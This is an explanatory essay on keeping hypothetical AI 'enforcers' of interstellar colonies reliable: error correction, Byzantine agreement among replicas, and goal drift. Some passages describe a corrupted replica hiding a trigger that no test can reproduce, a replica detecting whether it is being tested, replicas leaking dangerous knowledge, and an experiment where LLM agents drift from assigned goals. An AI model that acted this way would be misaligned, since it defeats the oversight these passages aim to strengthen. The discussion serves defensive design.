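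The code uses seven bits where three copies would use twelve, but it can't correct two errors in one block. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only check 1 fails, so the machine wrongly flips position 1 too, leaving three wrong bits. Engineers often add an eighth bit, a parity check on the whole block, so that the machine can detect a double error and leave the block alone.

Reed–Solomon codes protect larger chunks of data and work well when a whole disk or building is lost. To protect the numbers 3 and 5, a machine can treat them as the heights of a straight line at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The line is *y* = 3 + 2*x*, so its heights at *x* = 2 and *x* = 3 are 7 and 9. The machine stores 3, 5, 7 and 9 in four different places. Any two of them determine the line, and therefore the other two. If all four survive but the 7 has turned into an 8, the other three still lie on one line and the 8 doesn't,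 so the machine can find and correct the error. Practical codes use curves through many more points. For example, a machine can turn ten pieces of data into twenty and send one to each of twenty sites, and the data will survive the loss of any ten sites. Keeping two plain copies of each piece takes up as much space, but losing the wrong two sites would destroy a piece.

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from a whole file. With a good 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file has about one chance in 10<sup>77</sup> of producing the same number as the original. A checksum can't repair the file, but it shows whether a repair has worked, and it is so short that a machine can keep thousands of copies of it.

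All these codes fail if too many errors accumulate, so machines also need to read their data regularly, correct any flipped bits and write the result back, a process engineers call scrubbing.

### What Shannon and von Neumann proved

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding work of information theory, showed that every noisy channel has a capacity, the share of the data it carries that can be useful message. Below that capacity, codes with long enough blocks can make the chance of error arbitrarily small, which no code can do above it. A channel that flips 1% of bits at random has a capacity of about 92%, so less than 10% extra data is enough for near-perfect transmission. Storing three copies of everything would still leave 0.03% of the bits wrong. The theorem doesn't specify how to build such codes, but Finnveden and colleagues note that the best modern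 ones come close to the limit.

Storage is also a channel that carries data through time, and its capacity falls as damage accumulates. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping every year and nobody repairs anything. After a million years, about 43% of the bits are wrong, and even a perfect error-correcting code would need about 75 times the original storage to recover the data. After ten million years, it would need about 300 million billion times the original storage. Regular repair takes far fewer resources than storing enough copies to survive without it.

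But a machine has to do the repairing, and machines make mistakes too. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) treated error as a normal part of a machine's operation and asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. His technique, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same signal, and each component with many working in parallel. After each step, a restoring stage takes wires from the bundle three at a time and outputs the majority signal. If 10% of the wires are wrong, one restoring stage reduces the error to about 2.8%, and a second reduces it to about 0.23%.

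The restoring parts also fail sometimes. If each gives the wrong output one time in a thousand, the share of wrong wires settles at about one in a thousand and stays there, however long the machine runs. If the parts fail more than one time in six, three-way voting cannot correct errors as fast as they appear, and the signal is eventually lost.

Below that threshold, high reliability takes little extra hardware. Each addition to the bundle divides the chance of failure by a constant factor, so the bundle has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Suppose two extra parts per operation make failure ten times rarer. For a machine to perform 10<sup>30</sup> operations with a one-in-a-million chance of any failure, each operation may fail only once in 10<sup>36</sup> times, which takes 72 parts. Squaring the number of operations to 10<sup>60</sup> raises that to 132 parts,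 less than twice as many.

Von Neumann had to assume that the complicated wiring between the parts never failed. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, removed that assumption for a simple machine, a row of identical cells that each respond only to their neighbours. Ordinary voting fails there, because a cell inside a patch of wrong cells has only neighbours that agree with it. In Gács's design, cells form blocks that behave like larger and more reliable cells, those form larger blocks, and so on. The cells also repair the block structure. Gács notes that no device with a fixed number of unreliable cells can keep even one bit for ever, but the possible storage time grows exponentially with the number of cells.

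The proof covers cells that make an occasional mistake and then work normally again, not cells that break permanently. A colony's computers will wear out, so exact storage also requires people or machines to keep replacing them.

### A billion years of storage

Suppose an enforcer takes up 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 125 terabytes, and must be preserved for a billion years. Each copy of each bit independently has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year, and once a year a machine resets every copy to the majority value for that bit.

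With *N* copies, a bit is lost if at least *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 of them flip in the same year. The expected number of wrong bits at the end is then roughly

10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> × C(*N*, *m*) × (10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>*m*</sup>,

where C(*N*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* copies out of *N*. The last column repeats the calculation for 10<sup>15</sup> colonies, the number of settled star systems that Forethought's plan would have to cover.

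| Copies | Flips in one year that lose a bit | Wrong bits in one colony | Wrong bits in 10<sup>15</sup> colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 5 | 3 | 10 million | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 7 | 4 | 35 | 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 9 | 5 | 0.0001 | 1.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| 11 | 6 | 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 460,000 |
| 13 | 7 | 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 1.7 |
| 15 | 8 | 6 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 0.000006 |

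Three copies are nearly useless, since they lose about one bit in every 300. Nine are plenty for one colony, and fifteen are enough for a million billion colonies. Forethought's demand for almost perfect reliability therefore looks much less absurd, at least for storage.

The result depends heavily on how often the machines make repairs. If they repair once a century instead of once a year, nine copies lose about 12,600 bits instead of probably none. But one flip per million years is a pessimistic rate. If each copy of a bit had a 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> chance of flipping per day, roughly one in 180 million per year, and the machines repaired every day, five copies would have about a one-in-80,000 chance of losing even one bit in a billion years.

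### When one event hits every copy

The table depends on the assumption that the copies fail independently. Finnveden and colleagues consider this fair for small hardware errors but not for larger accidents, because a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance each year of an event that ruins all the copies together. Over a billion years, that adds a risk of 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 0.001. The total risk is about 0.0011 with nine copies and 0.0010 with either eleven or a thousand. Across 10<sup>15</sup> colonies, about a trillion would lose the file. For fewer than one colony to lose it, the yearly chance of a shared accident would have to be below 10<sup>−24</sup>.

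Nobody could confirm by testing that something happens less than once in a trillion years. To be 95% confident, engineers would have to observe about three trillion machine-years without seeing it, for example three million machines for a million years each.

Scattering the copies makes shared accidents rarer. Suppose a colony keeps its data at five sites far apart, each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being destroyed on any day, and the colony replaces a lost site within a day. The chance that all five fail on the same day is then 10<sup>−15</sup>, or about one in 2,700 over a billion years. With five copies of every bit at each site, the colony needs 25 copies, or about three petabytes, which is very little for a civilisation that builds starships. Finnveden and colleagues add that accidents big enough to destroy a site are usually easy to notice, so people or machines can replace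 what is missing.

A bad repair would be harder to notice. The repair program has permission to rewrite every copy, so if it miscounts a vote, it can replace all the good data with bad data and report success. An enforcer's designers could reduce this risk by repairing one site at a time, checking each result against the checksum before moving on, and using differently written programs at different sites. These steps would not protect against a design flaw that all the sites share.

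### What happens in real machines

NASA's Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is probably the best real example of a computer that has had to maintain itself far from Earth. In November 2023 it stopped sending readable data. Engineers requested a readout of the memory and found that about 3% of the memory in one of its computers was corrupted (NASA, *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*). They suspected that a single chip had failed, possibly because an energetic particle hit it or because it wore out after 46 years.

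Voyager 1's engineers couldn't repair the chip, and no other part of the memory had room for all the lost code. According to JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth*, they split the code into sections, stored them wherever they fit and updated every reference to the old locations. They sent the first batch on 18 April 2024, and two days later they received data on the spacecraft's condition for the first time in five months.

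Voyager's information survived because it also existed on Earth, along with people who understood it. Signals took 22½ hours each way, so the engineers could get an answer to a question in two days. The same exchange with a colony 50 light-years away takes a century, so the colony must already have both the spare copy and the ability to improvise. An enforcer would also need a factory for new chips, which Voyager lacks.

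Voyager 1 broke down again in November 2026, within days of becoming the first spacecraft a full light-day from Earth. It is sending a strong radio signal that contains no data (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*). In late November NASA was still diagnosing the problem (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*). The project manager, Suzanne Dodd, expects more faults because of the spacecraft's age and distance. A local technician with new parts could fix everything that has gone wrong so far, but Voyager 1 is not yet fifty years old, and the enforcers are supposed to last millions of years.

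Voyager's faults were obvious, but a worse kind produces wrong answers with no warning. In 2021 engineers at Google and Meta separately reported such faults in a small number of their data-centre processors. Google put the rate at a few processor cores in every several thousand machines. One of Meta's cores calculated the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup> as 0 instead of 156, but calculated 1.1<sup>52</sup> correctly. One of Google's cores made an encryption error that it reversed when decrypting, so it could recover the files it had encrypted, but any other core that decrypted them got gibberish.

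A storage code doesn't catch this kind of fault. If a processor miscalculates and then encodes the wrong result, the stored data still pass the code's check. The encryption case also shows that a machine can pass its own test because the fault affects the test in the same way as the work. Checks are much more useful if different hardware does them, ideally hardware of a different design from a different factory.

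Two undamaged copies on working machines can also produce slightly different results. On most computers, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. An AI system performs trillions of such sums, and rounding differences could lead copies in two colonies to decide a very close case differently. Designers can prevent this by fixing the order of every calculation, which makes the system somewhat slower.

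### Copying from probe to probe

If probes hop five light-years at a time, a line of colonies across the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way is 20,000 generations long. Suppose each colony copies 10<sup>15</sup> bits from its parent and makes one uncorrected error, an excellent rate by most standards. The last colony has about 20,000 wrong bits. If each colony checks its copy only against its parent's, it passes on every error the parent inherited, because the two copies match on those bits.

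Alternatively, every probe can carry the checksum that the builders calculated on Earth. Each colony keeps one sealed master copy that no program may run or edit, and makes its working copies from that. Before a probe leaves, the colony calculates the checksum of the new master and compares it with the one from Earth. If they differ, it repairs the copy or makes another. Errors then don't accumulate, because the twenty-thousandth generation is checked against the same number as the first. Even with 10<sup>15</sup> launches, the chance that random damage ever gets past a 256-bit checksum is about one in 10<sup>62</sup>. But a colony that wanted to tamper with the data could also lie about the checksum.

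Living things mostly lack such a standard. Around 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be for natural selection to preserve a genetic message. If the best version of a message leaves σ times as many offspring as its mutants, has *L* letters and miscopies each letter with probability *u*, it survives only if

σ × (1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup> > 1, or roughly *L* < ln σ / *u*.

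Past this limit, called the error threshold, mutants appear faster than selection can remove them, and the message is lost. With a tenfold advantage, a virus of 10,000 letters needs an error rate below about 2 in 10,000. A message of 10<sup>15</sup> bits would need a rate below about 2 in 10<sup>15</sup>.

Colonies that check copies against Earth's number don't depend on this limit, because they discard bad copies before running them. Selection would be a poor backup because it preserves whatever spreads best, and an enforcer that had lost its restrictions on launches might spread better than an intact one.

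Writers on self-replicating probes have worried about copying errors since at least 1983, when Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that aliens would avoid building such probes for fear of mutations. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) replies that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and would design the machines carefully. It also notes that mutants that prey on other probes would have trouble catching any that fly away at the same top speed. That doesn't help settled colonies, which stay where they are.

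*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) explores whether probes could recognise their own kind and so avoid eating them. One option is to tolerate small mutations, so that anything close enough counts as "self". This would be dangerous in an enforcer if each copy were compared only with its parent, since many small changes can add up to a large departure from the original. The paper also suggests that a faulty probe might destroy itself, as a cell with irreparable DNA often does, but cells sometimes fail to do this, which can lead to cancer. An enforcer designed to self-destruct could also do so by mistake, because one damaged checksum could make a healthy system shut down and leave its colony without an enforcer.

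Exact data are not enough if the machines that read them get worse. Axel Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating probes could decline "without a single bit being changed". A slightly inaccurate lathe makes slightly inaccurate parts for the next lathe, which makes worse ones. In Kowald's illustration, each generation works 5% less well than the one before, and replication stops once a probe is down to 10% of its original function. A probe takes 500 years to fly to the next star, five light-years away, and at first about 500 more to build a copy. Because degraded probes build more slowly, they take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100, and they never get past 225 light-years.

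Kowald agrees that engineers could avoid this in principle. Living cells face the same problem, since ribosomes, which build proteins, are partly made of proteins, but ribosomes are accurate enough for the errors to settle at a low, stable level. Kowald argues that nobody would bother to build probes that accurate, because accuracy takes time and extra equipment, and people with finite lives want quick results from nearby stars.

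That is a reasonable guess about explorers, but anyone who sends out enforcers has a strong reason to make the copying accurate. Errors also carry over only if each generation measures its tools against the previous generation's. A probe can instead measure length against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same around every star. Machinists have long made flat plates without a flat original, by grinding three rough plates against each other in turn.

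Kowald's trade-off is more worrying in a race. If colonies are competing for unsettled stars, those that skip quality checks launch sooner, and the enforcers aboard their probes run on worse and worse hardware. The launch rules would have to cover both a probe's cargo and the accuracy of its factories.

### Errors on purpose

Formation Research, a group that studies how societies could get stuck with bad values, worries that this kind of copying would work too well. It accepts the argument of Finnveden and colleagues that digital systems could preserve their goals without error, and fears an immortal dictator or AI system that does so. It suggests deliberately weakening such systems, for example by adding random noise to their parameters while they run, restarting them regularly, or designing them to stop working after a certain time.

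Noise is a poor choice for an enforcer because it would make the system less competent at everything, including recognising a real catastrophe. Random changes are also no more likely to improve a bad rule than to ruin a good one. Formation Research says its ideas are for systems of roughly human ability and might fail against a superintelligence, which is what Forethought wants the enforcer to be. A fixed end date is more promising, because colonists could prepare for it. But the date would need error correction as much as any other rule, since an enforcer with a damaged copy might never switch itself off.

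## How would the copies check one another and agree?

Repairing a stored file is fairly easy because a damaged bit looks the same to everyone who reads it. A running enforcer can fail in a worse way. A replica corrupted by an accident or an intruder may report to a second replica that a probe is safe to launch and to a third that the probe carries a weapon. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, meaning that a component sends false or conflicting messages instead of just stopping. A colony with only one enforcer could not catch such a fault, so it would need several replicas at separate sites and a way for the uncorrupted ones to reach the same decision whatever messages the corrupted ones send.

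### Why three replicas can't cope with one liar

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagined generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants, and two things have to be true afterwards:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

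In a computer system, the commander is whichever component supplies a piece of information, and the lieutenants are the processors that use it. (The generals were originally Albanian. In a later note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport recalled that Jack Goldberg had pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania, and suggested finding another name.)

Suppose a colony has three replicas, A, B and C. A inspects a probe and reports to B and C, which each control a lock on the launch pad. If A is honest, it reports "safe" to both, but C is corrupted and tells B that A said "unsafe". B still has to accept "safe", because that is what an honest A told it.

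Now suppose A is the corrupted replica. It reports "safe" to B and "unsafe" to C, and C truthfully tells B that A said "unsafe". B has received the same messages as when C was lying, so it accepts "safe" again. By the same reasoning, C has to accept A's report of "unsafe". The two honest replicas have now reached opposite decisions, and exchanging more messages won't help if A's lies stay consistent.

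Lamport and colleagues advised readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, since they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results, but a rigorous proof reaches the same conclusion. The result also extends to larger groups. If six replicas could tolerate two liars, then three machines could each run two of the six and so tolerate one liar, which is impossible. In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 replicas to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so it needs four for one fault, seven for two and ten for three. Approximate agreement, such as generals attacking within ten minutes of one another, requires just as many.

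Adding a fourth replica, D, solves the problem. A reports to B, C and D, which tell one another what they heard, and each takes the majority. If A honestly reports "safe" and D lies, B still has two reports of "safe" against one of "unsafe". If A lies, the other three honestly pass on what they received, so they all end up with the same three reports and the same majority. This method takes 9 messages with four replicas, 156 with seven and 3,609 with ten.

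Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier. If A signs both "safe" and "unsafe", B and C will see both signatures when they compare messages, recognize that A is faulty, and fall back on a default such as keeping the pad locked. Lamport and colleagues proved that this works for any number of faulty copies. But B needs a time limit on waiting for C's message, and an attacker who can delay the message past that limit may be able to make B and C reach different decisions.

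### One decision by seven replicas

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol that never gives contradictory answers, however late the messages arrive. It needs 3*f* + 1 replicas to tolerate *f* corrupted ones, even though it uses signatures. Up to *f* of the *n* replicas may never answer, so the group must be able to proceed after hearing from *n* − *f*. But the silent replicas may be honest but slow, in which case *f* of those that did answer may be corrupted. The honest answers must outnumber the corrupted ones, so *n* − 2*f* > *f*, which means *n* > 3*f*.

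If replicas could crash but never send false messages, 2*f* + 1 of them would be enough to tolerate *f* crashes, as Liskov (2010) explained in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. At least *f* + 1 replicas would have a record of every decision, so at least one of them would survive *f* crashes. It takes five replicas to tolerate two crashes, compared with seven to tolerate two that send false messages.

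Suppose a colony has seven replicas, numbered 0 to 6. Replicas 5 and 6 are corrupted, and the spaceport asks whether a probe may leave. In the version of the protocol that Castro and Liskov described in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), one round works like this:

1. The port sends its request to all seven replicas. Replica 0 is the current primary, which chooses the order in which the group handles requests.
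2. Replica 0 gives the request the next free number, say 812, and tells the others.
3. Each honest replica checks that it hasn't already accepted a different request as number 812, and then tells all the others that it accepts this one. It waits until it knows that five replicas, counting itself and the primary, support the same request under that number. Replicas 0 to 4 are enough, so 5 and 6 can't block the decision by staying silent.
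4. Each replica that has seen this support announces the fact. When it has five such announcements, including its own, it treats the number as final. It deals with any earlier requests and then applies the launch rules to the probe.
5. Each replica sends its answer to the port, which acts once it has three identical answers. At most two replicas are corrupted, so at least one of the three is honest.

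Requiring support from five of the seven replicas prevents conflicting decisions because any two groups of five share at least three members. At most two of those are corrupted, so at least one honest replica belongs to both groups, and an honest replica never supports two different requests under the same number. This protection would fail with three corrupted replicas. They could join two honest replicas in approving one request as number 812 and the other two in approving a different request under the same number, so both decisions would have five supporters.

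The announcements in step 4 protect the decision if the primary fails. If replica 0, the primary, stalls, the others eventually stop waiting and replica 1 takes over. Replica 1 first collects records from five replicas, and at least one record from an honest replica will show any decision that was already final.

This checking slows a system down surprisingly little. Castro and Liskov built a shared file system on the protocol and tested it with four and seven replicas. It ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary unreplicated file systems.

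An enforcer that must last millions of years will probably suffer more than two faults. Castro and Liskov propose restoring each replica regularly, even when nobody suspects a fault. The group can then survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty within the same short period. Suppose each of seven replicas has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted on any day. If nobody restores them, the third one fails after about 1,400 years on average. If the colony restores every replica once a day, three must fail on the same day to defeat the group, and the chance of that in a million years is about one in 80 million. Among 10 billion colonies, it would still happen about 130 times. With ten replicas per colony, which tolerate three faults, the expected number falls below 0.001. These figures assume independent failures, and Castro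 and Liskov warn that replication has little benefit when the replicas tend to fail together.

The protocol also can't prevent leaks. Each replica needs the information in readable form to work with it, so a single corrupted replica can reveal everything it has. This is a more serious problem for an enforcer than for a file system, because every replica has to know roughly how somebody would trigger vacuum decay in order to recognise an attempt. If one of the seven leaked this to the colonists, the other six could outvote it on every later decision but couldn't undo the harm. Giving that knowledge only to a few specialised monitors would be safer, although a smaller group tolerates fewer corrupted replicas.

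### What distance does

In steps 2 to 4, the replicas send three messages in a row, and each must arrive before the next can leave. The table shows how long this takes if the replicas have to wait for one another across various distances.

| Where the replicas are | Three messages in a row |
|---|---|
| Earth and the Moon | 4 seconds |
| Earth and Mars | 9 to 66 minutes |
| Earth and Neptune | 12 hours |
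| the Sun and Proxima Centauri | about 13 years |
| colonies 50 light-years apart | 150 years |
| opposite sides of the Milky Way | about 300,000 years |

A colony could therefore spread its replicas over a whole planetary system and still decide about a launch the same day. It couldn't depend on the vote of a replica in the next system, because the port would wait more than a decade for each answer. So each colony needs its own complete group of at least four replicas.

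Copies in different galaxies would have trouble agreeing even if they could wait a long time for messages. Castro and Liskov's protocol never gives contradictory answers, but it is only certain to produce an answer if message delays don't keep growing faster than time passes. This is a modest condition on the internet, where network faults are eventually repaired. It fails between distant galaxies because the expansion of the universe lengthens the delays until messages stop arriving.

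Colonies around different stars are much like a computer network that has split in two. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* reviews a trade-off that the computer scientist Eric Brewer introduced in 2000. While messages can't cross the split, a system can keep its records consistent or keep answering every request, but not both.

Suppose two colonies ten light-years apart, Ash and Birch, share a register of who owns which star. A settler on Ash claims a star, and the next day a settler on Birch asks for the same one. News of the first claim hasn't reached Birch yet. The enforcer there can wait ten years to be sure of hearing about any earlier claim, or approve the request now and risk giving the star away twice.

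Banks have the same problem when a cash machine loses its connection. Many machines then let each customer withdraw up to a fixed sum, perhaps $200, and the bank deals with any overdrafts later. Enforcers could similarly divide up the stars before anyone leaves, so that Birch never needs to see Ash's records.

A rule suits an isolated enforcer if the colony's own records are enough to apply it. Examples are "No probe may leave without an enforcer" and a ban on building a device to trigger vacuum decay. Jordan Stone has considered a limit on how many star systems one group may own, but an isolated enforcer could not apply it because nobody in a colony can count what the group owns elsewhere. Local records are enough for the most important duties in Forethought's plan, but not for contracts between distant traders or taxes for galactic projects. Those would need fixed shares, long waits or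 corrections afterwards.

When an enforcer can't tell whether something is allowed, it should usually choose an option it can reverse. For example, it can hold a probe on the pad for a year and then release it, but it can't call back one that left at nine-tenths of the speed of light. Waiting isn't always safe, though, because a colony under attack may lose everything in the meantime.

The colonies can still compare records later. If Ash sends Birch a signed log of its decisions and the evidence behind them, Birch can give the same evidence to its own replicas and check whether they reach the same decisions. A mismatch shows that something is wrong at one end. The log is ten years old when it arrives, though, so the comparison may warn other colonies about Ash but can't prevent what Ash has already done.

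### What the replicas can vote on

Voting is simplest when honest replicas should produce identical outputs, as Castro and Liskov's protocol requires. The replicas have to start in the same state, and the same sequence of requests must always give the same results. They also have to agree on the inputs. Two honest replicas that read a changing gauge at slightly different moments get different numbers, so the group has to settle on one reading before any replica calculates with it.

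The replicas can all agree on a false reading. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a broken instrument supplies nonsense, their solution only ensures that every processor uses the same nonsense. If someone hides a probe's weapon from the spaceport's only scanner, all seven replicas will agree that the probe is clean. The remedy is to use several scanners, preferably of different kinds, and have the replicas agree on what each one reported. This still fails if no scanner was built to find that kind of weapon.

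Judging a new kind of case is harder, because two copies with different experiences may reasonably disagree. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes a kind of jury for this. For each important decision, the institution starts up several copies of the original AI system, which have learned nothing since its makers approved it. Each copy receives a different summary of the situation, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies discuss the case before they decide, and they can also advise on how to brief further copies.

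Suppose physicists in a colony want to focus a huge number of particles on a single point. The shared code forbids attempts to trigger vacuum decay, but nobody on Earth foresaw this experiment. The enforcer starts seven fresh copies. Three read the physicists' case first, three read the objections first, and one sees the raw data before any argument. If all seven approve, the order probably made no difference. If each copy sides with whichever argument it read first, the verdict depends on reading order, which the copies themselves would consider irrelevant, and the enforcer shouldn't rely on it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could then pick an option that is certainly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best one. Here, that would be postponing the experiment.

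A jury of copies is good at removing random errors. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, a majority of seven is wrong about 0.3% of the time, and a majority of 21 about once in 740,000 cases. But if the case is misleading in a way that gives every copy a 60% chance of error, a majority of seven is wrong 71% of the time and a majority of 21 is wrong 83% of the time. A larger jury is then more likely to be wrong, and its wrong answer also looks better supported.

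Changing the order of the briefings can't restore a fact that is missing from all of them, so whoever writes the summaries has a lot of power. The copies should be able to demand the original records and question the physicists. Starting up minds for one case and then switching them off may also be wrong in itself. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that the same may be true of some AI systems.

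Replicas also have to vote on whether something has altered one of them. Comparing its program with the stored master copy catches tampering but not harmful changes from learning. To find those, the other replicas can copy the suspect and test the copies in simulated crises, such as discovering a plot that they ought to report. Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers at least as capable as the suspect will notice any flaw that would reveal the simulation.

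This method could miss a corrupted replica that behaves well until it sees something the testers can't produce. For example, the replica could wait to turn on the colony until it sees the two very large prime numbers that multiply to give a particular product. Recovering those primes from the product is extremely hard, so no simulation would contain them, but the replica could easily check them by multiplying. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a replica closely whenever it meets an input that nobody could have tested. They would also inspect its internal computations, where an effort to work out whether it is being tested would be a warning sign.

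If a few testers notice that the others may have absorbed the suspect's bad ideas, they can raise the alarm, and the institution can reset them all. Resetting any suspect without a trial might be simpler, since a replica restored by mistake loses only some recent experience. Expelling a replica is riskier, because a smaller group can withstand fewer lying members.

### When two branches meet

Two lines of colonies that left Earth in different directions may meet again after a million years. Their enforcers would have the same shared code, but would have applied it to different cases and developed different habits. In *AGI and Lock-in*, the answer is an algorithm for settling such differences, fixed before the branches separate and preserved perfectly in both. Its details are open, but the methods that engineers use to rejoin split networks suggest how it might work:

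1. The branches exchange their rulings, and each ruling comes with a list of the earlier ones that its judges knew about. Readers can then tell whether one ruling took another into account or whether the judges worked separately.
2. Rulings that don't conflict go into a common record. This is easy for lists that only grow, such as a list of known dangers, because the combined list simply contains every entry. Deletions are more awkward. An entry that one branch removed will come back from the other branch's list, unless the first branch has also kept a list of what it removed.
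3. Where rulings conflict, the branches start a jury of fresh copies from the master that both inherited, and brief them on the two histories in different orders.
4. If the jury can't decide, a tie-breaking rule from the original code applies. The stricter ruling might win, for example.
5. The branches settle what to do about decisions that they can't reverse. If both have let settlers move to the same star, one group may have to accept compensation, as a passenger does when an airline has sold too many seats.

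This could work well for honest disagreements about the rules, but disputes about facts are harder. If two branches accuse each other of breaking the launch limits, they can't always tell which is lying. Even if each has seven replicas, the fourteen can't be counted as independent, because whatever corrupted one replica in a branch may have corrupted all of them. The 3*f* + 1 rule then applies to whole branches, so it takes four branches to tolerate one that lies. Signed records can expose a branch that sends different histories to different neighbours, since the neighbours can compare them, but not one that tells everyone the same false story.

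The tie-breaking rule also works only if the losing branch's enforcers obey it. If their goals have changed since the branches separated, they may ignore the rule even if their stored copy of it is error-free.

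## Does an exact copy keep the same goals as it learns?

Two enforcers can start from identical data, run without computing errors and still end up with different goals, because an enforcer has to learn about its colony, and learning changes it. Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its program correctly, but as *AGI and Lock-in* points out, it doesn't protect against changes that come from processing new information correctly. Goal drift occurs when such changes gradually alter what a system pursues.

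Formation Research is more confident that digital systems stay the same. It says digital rulers "don't fluctuate" as human ones do, and compares them to operating systems, which behave consistently after their hardware is replaced. But an enforcer would have to make judgments that an operating system doesn't, such as whether an unfamiliar machine is a weapon.

### How goals can change without any damage

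Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that change people's goals: bodily conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. People probably respond to these because responding helped their ancestors. An AI system doesn't have to get hungry or old, and designers who understood how training forms its goals could remove other causes too. But they can't remove new information, because an enforcer that learned nothing would be useless.

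Learning can change a goal through shortcuts. Suppose the shared code says to inspect every probe, and the enforcer has inspected 10,000 probes from one spaceport without finding anything wrong. It sensibly starts to inspect probes from there more briefly. After a few more shortcuts like this, its goal has become to inspect only probes that look suspicious, although the stored rule hasn't changed and nobody decided to relax it.

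A goal can also stop matching an agent's ontology, which is its model of what exists. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In one of the paper's examples, a machine has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may refer to something its new model doesn't contain.

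De Blanc tried to solve a toy version. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program looks for the translation between the two models that lets each predict the other's results as accurately as possible. It then gives each square in the new model the value of whatever that square translates to in the old one. The ends of the new corridor translate to the ends of the old one, so the agent still goes to the right end. The middle square has no clear equivalent, so the program treats it as half the old second square and half the old third.

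That ambiguity is harmless here, but it would matter if the rule were never to enter the third square. The middle square would then be half forbidden, and something other than the original rule would have to determine whether entering it was allowed. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The ban on triggering vacuum decay could become ambiguous in the same way if the code described it in terms of the Higgs field and physicists later replaced that concept with a better one.

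Even a rule written in familiar words may not settle a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose the rule is that no probe may leave without an enforcer, and colonists send a laser signal instructing an automatic station in another star system to build a factory. One replica might decide that the signal is a probe and another that it isn't, though neither has malfunctioned. The answer the colony's enforcer adopts will then influence how it decides the next case.

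How much of this matters depends on how an AI system holds its goals. Designers might be able to keep them separate from everything else the system knows, for example as a mathematical function that scores outcomes. New facts would then change the system's predictions but not its goals, and an exact copy of the goal file would prevent most drift. Human goals are spread through many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI goals are too, nobody can be confident that learning won't change them. But even De Blanc's agents, whose goals are perfectly separate, face a crisis, because a goal file refers to things described outside it.

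### Drift in today's AI agents

Language models combine the two designs. Their general dispositions are spread through billions of parameters, while their goal for a particular job is usually a written instruction. Both normally stay unchanged while the model works. Researchers can therefore use today's agents to test whether undamaged data are enough to keep behaviour stable, at least during one job.

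Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and stakeholder emails arguing for the other goal, but no instruction to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal, compared with its share without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2, and the maximum score was 1.

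With a simple statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when they were meant to pursue profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when they were meant to cut emissions. Telling them more emphatically that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, but every model drifted to some degree. Arike and colleagues found that agents became more likely to continue patterns in their past actions as the record of those actions grew longer.

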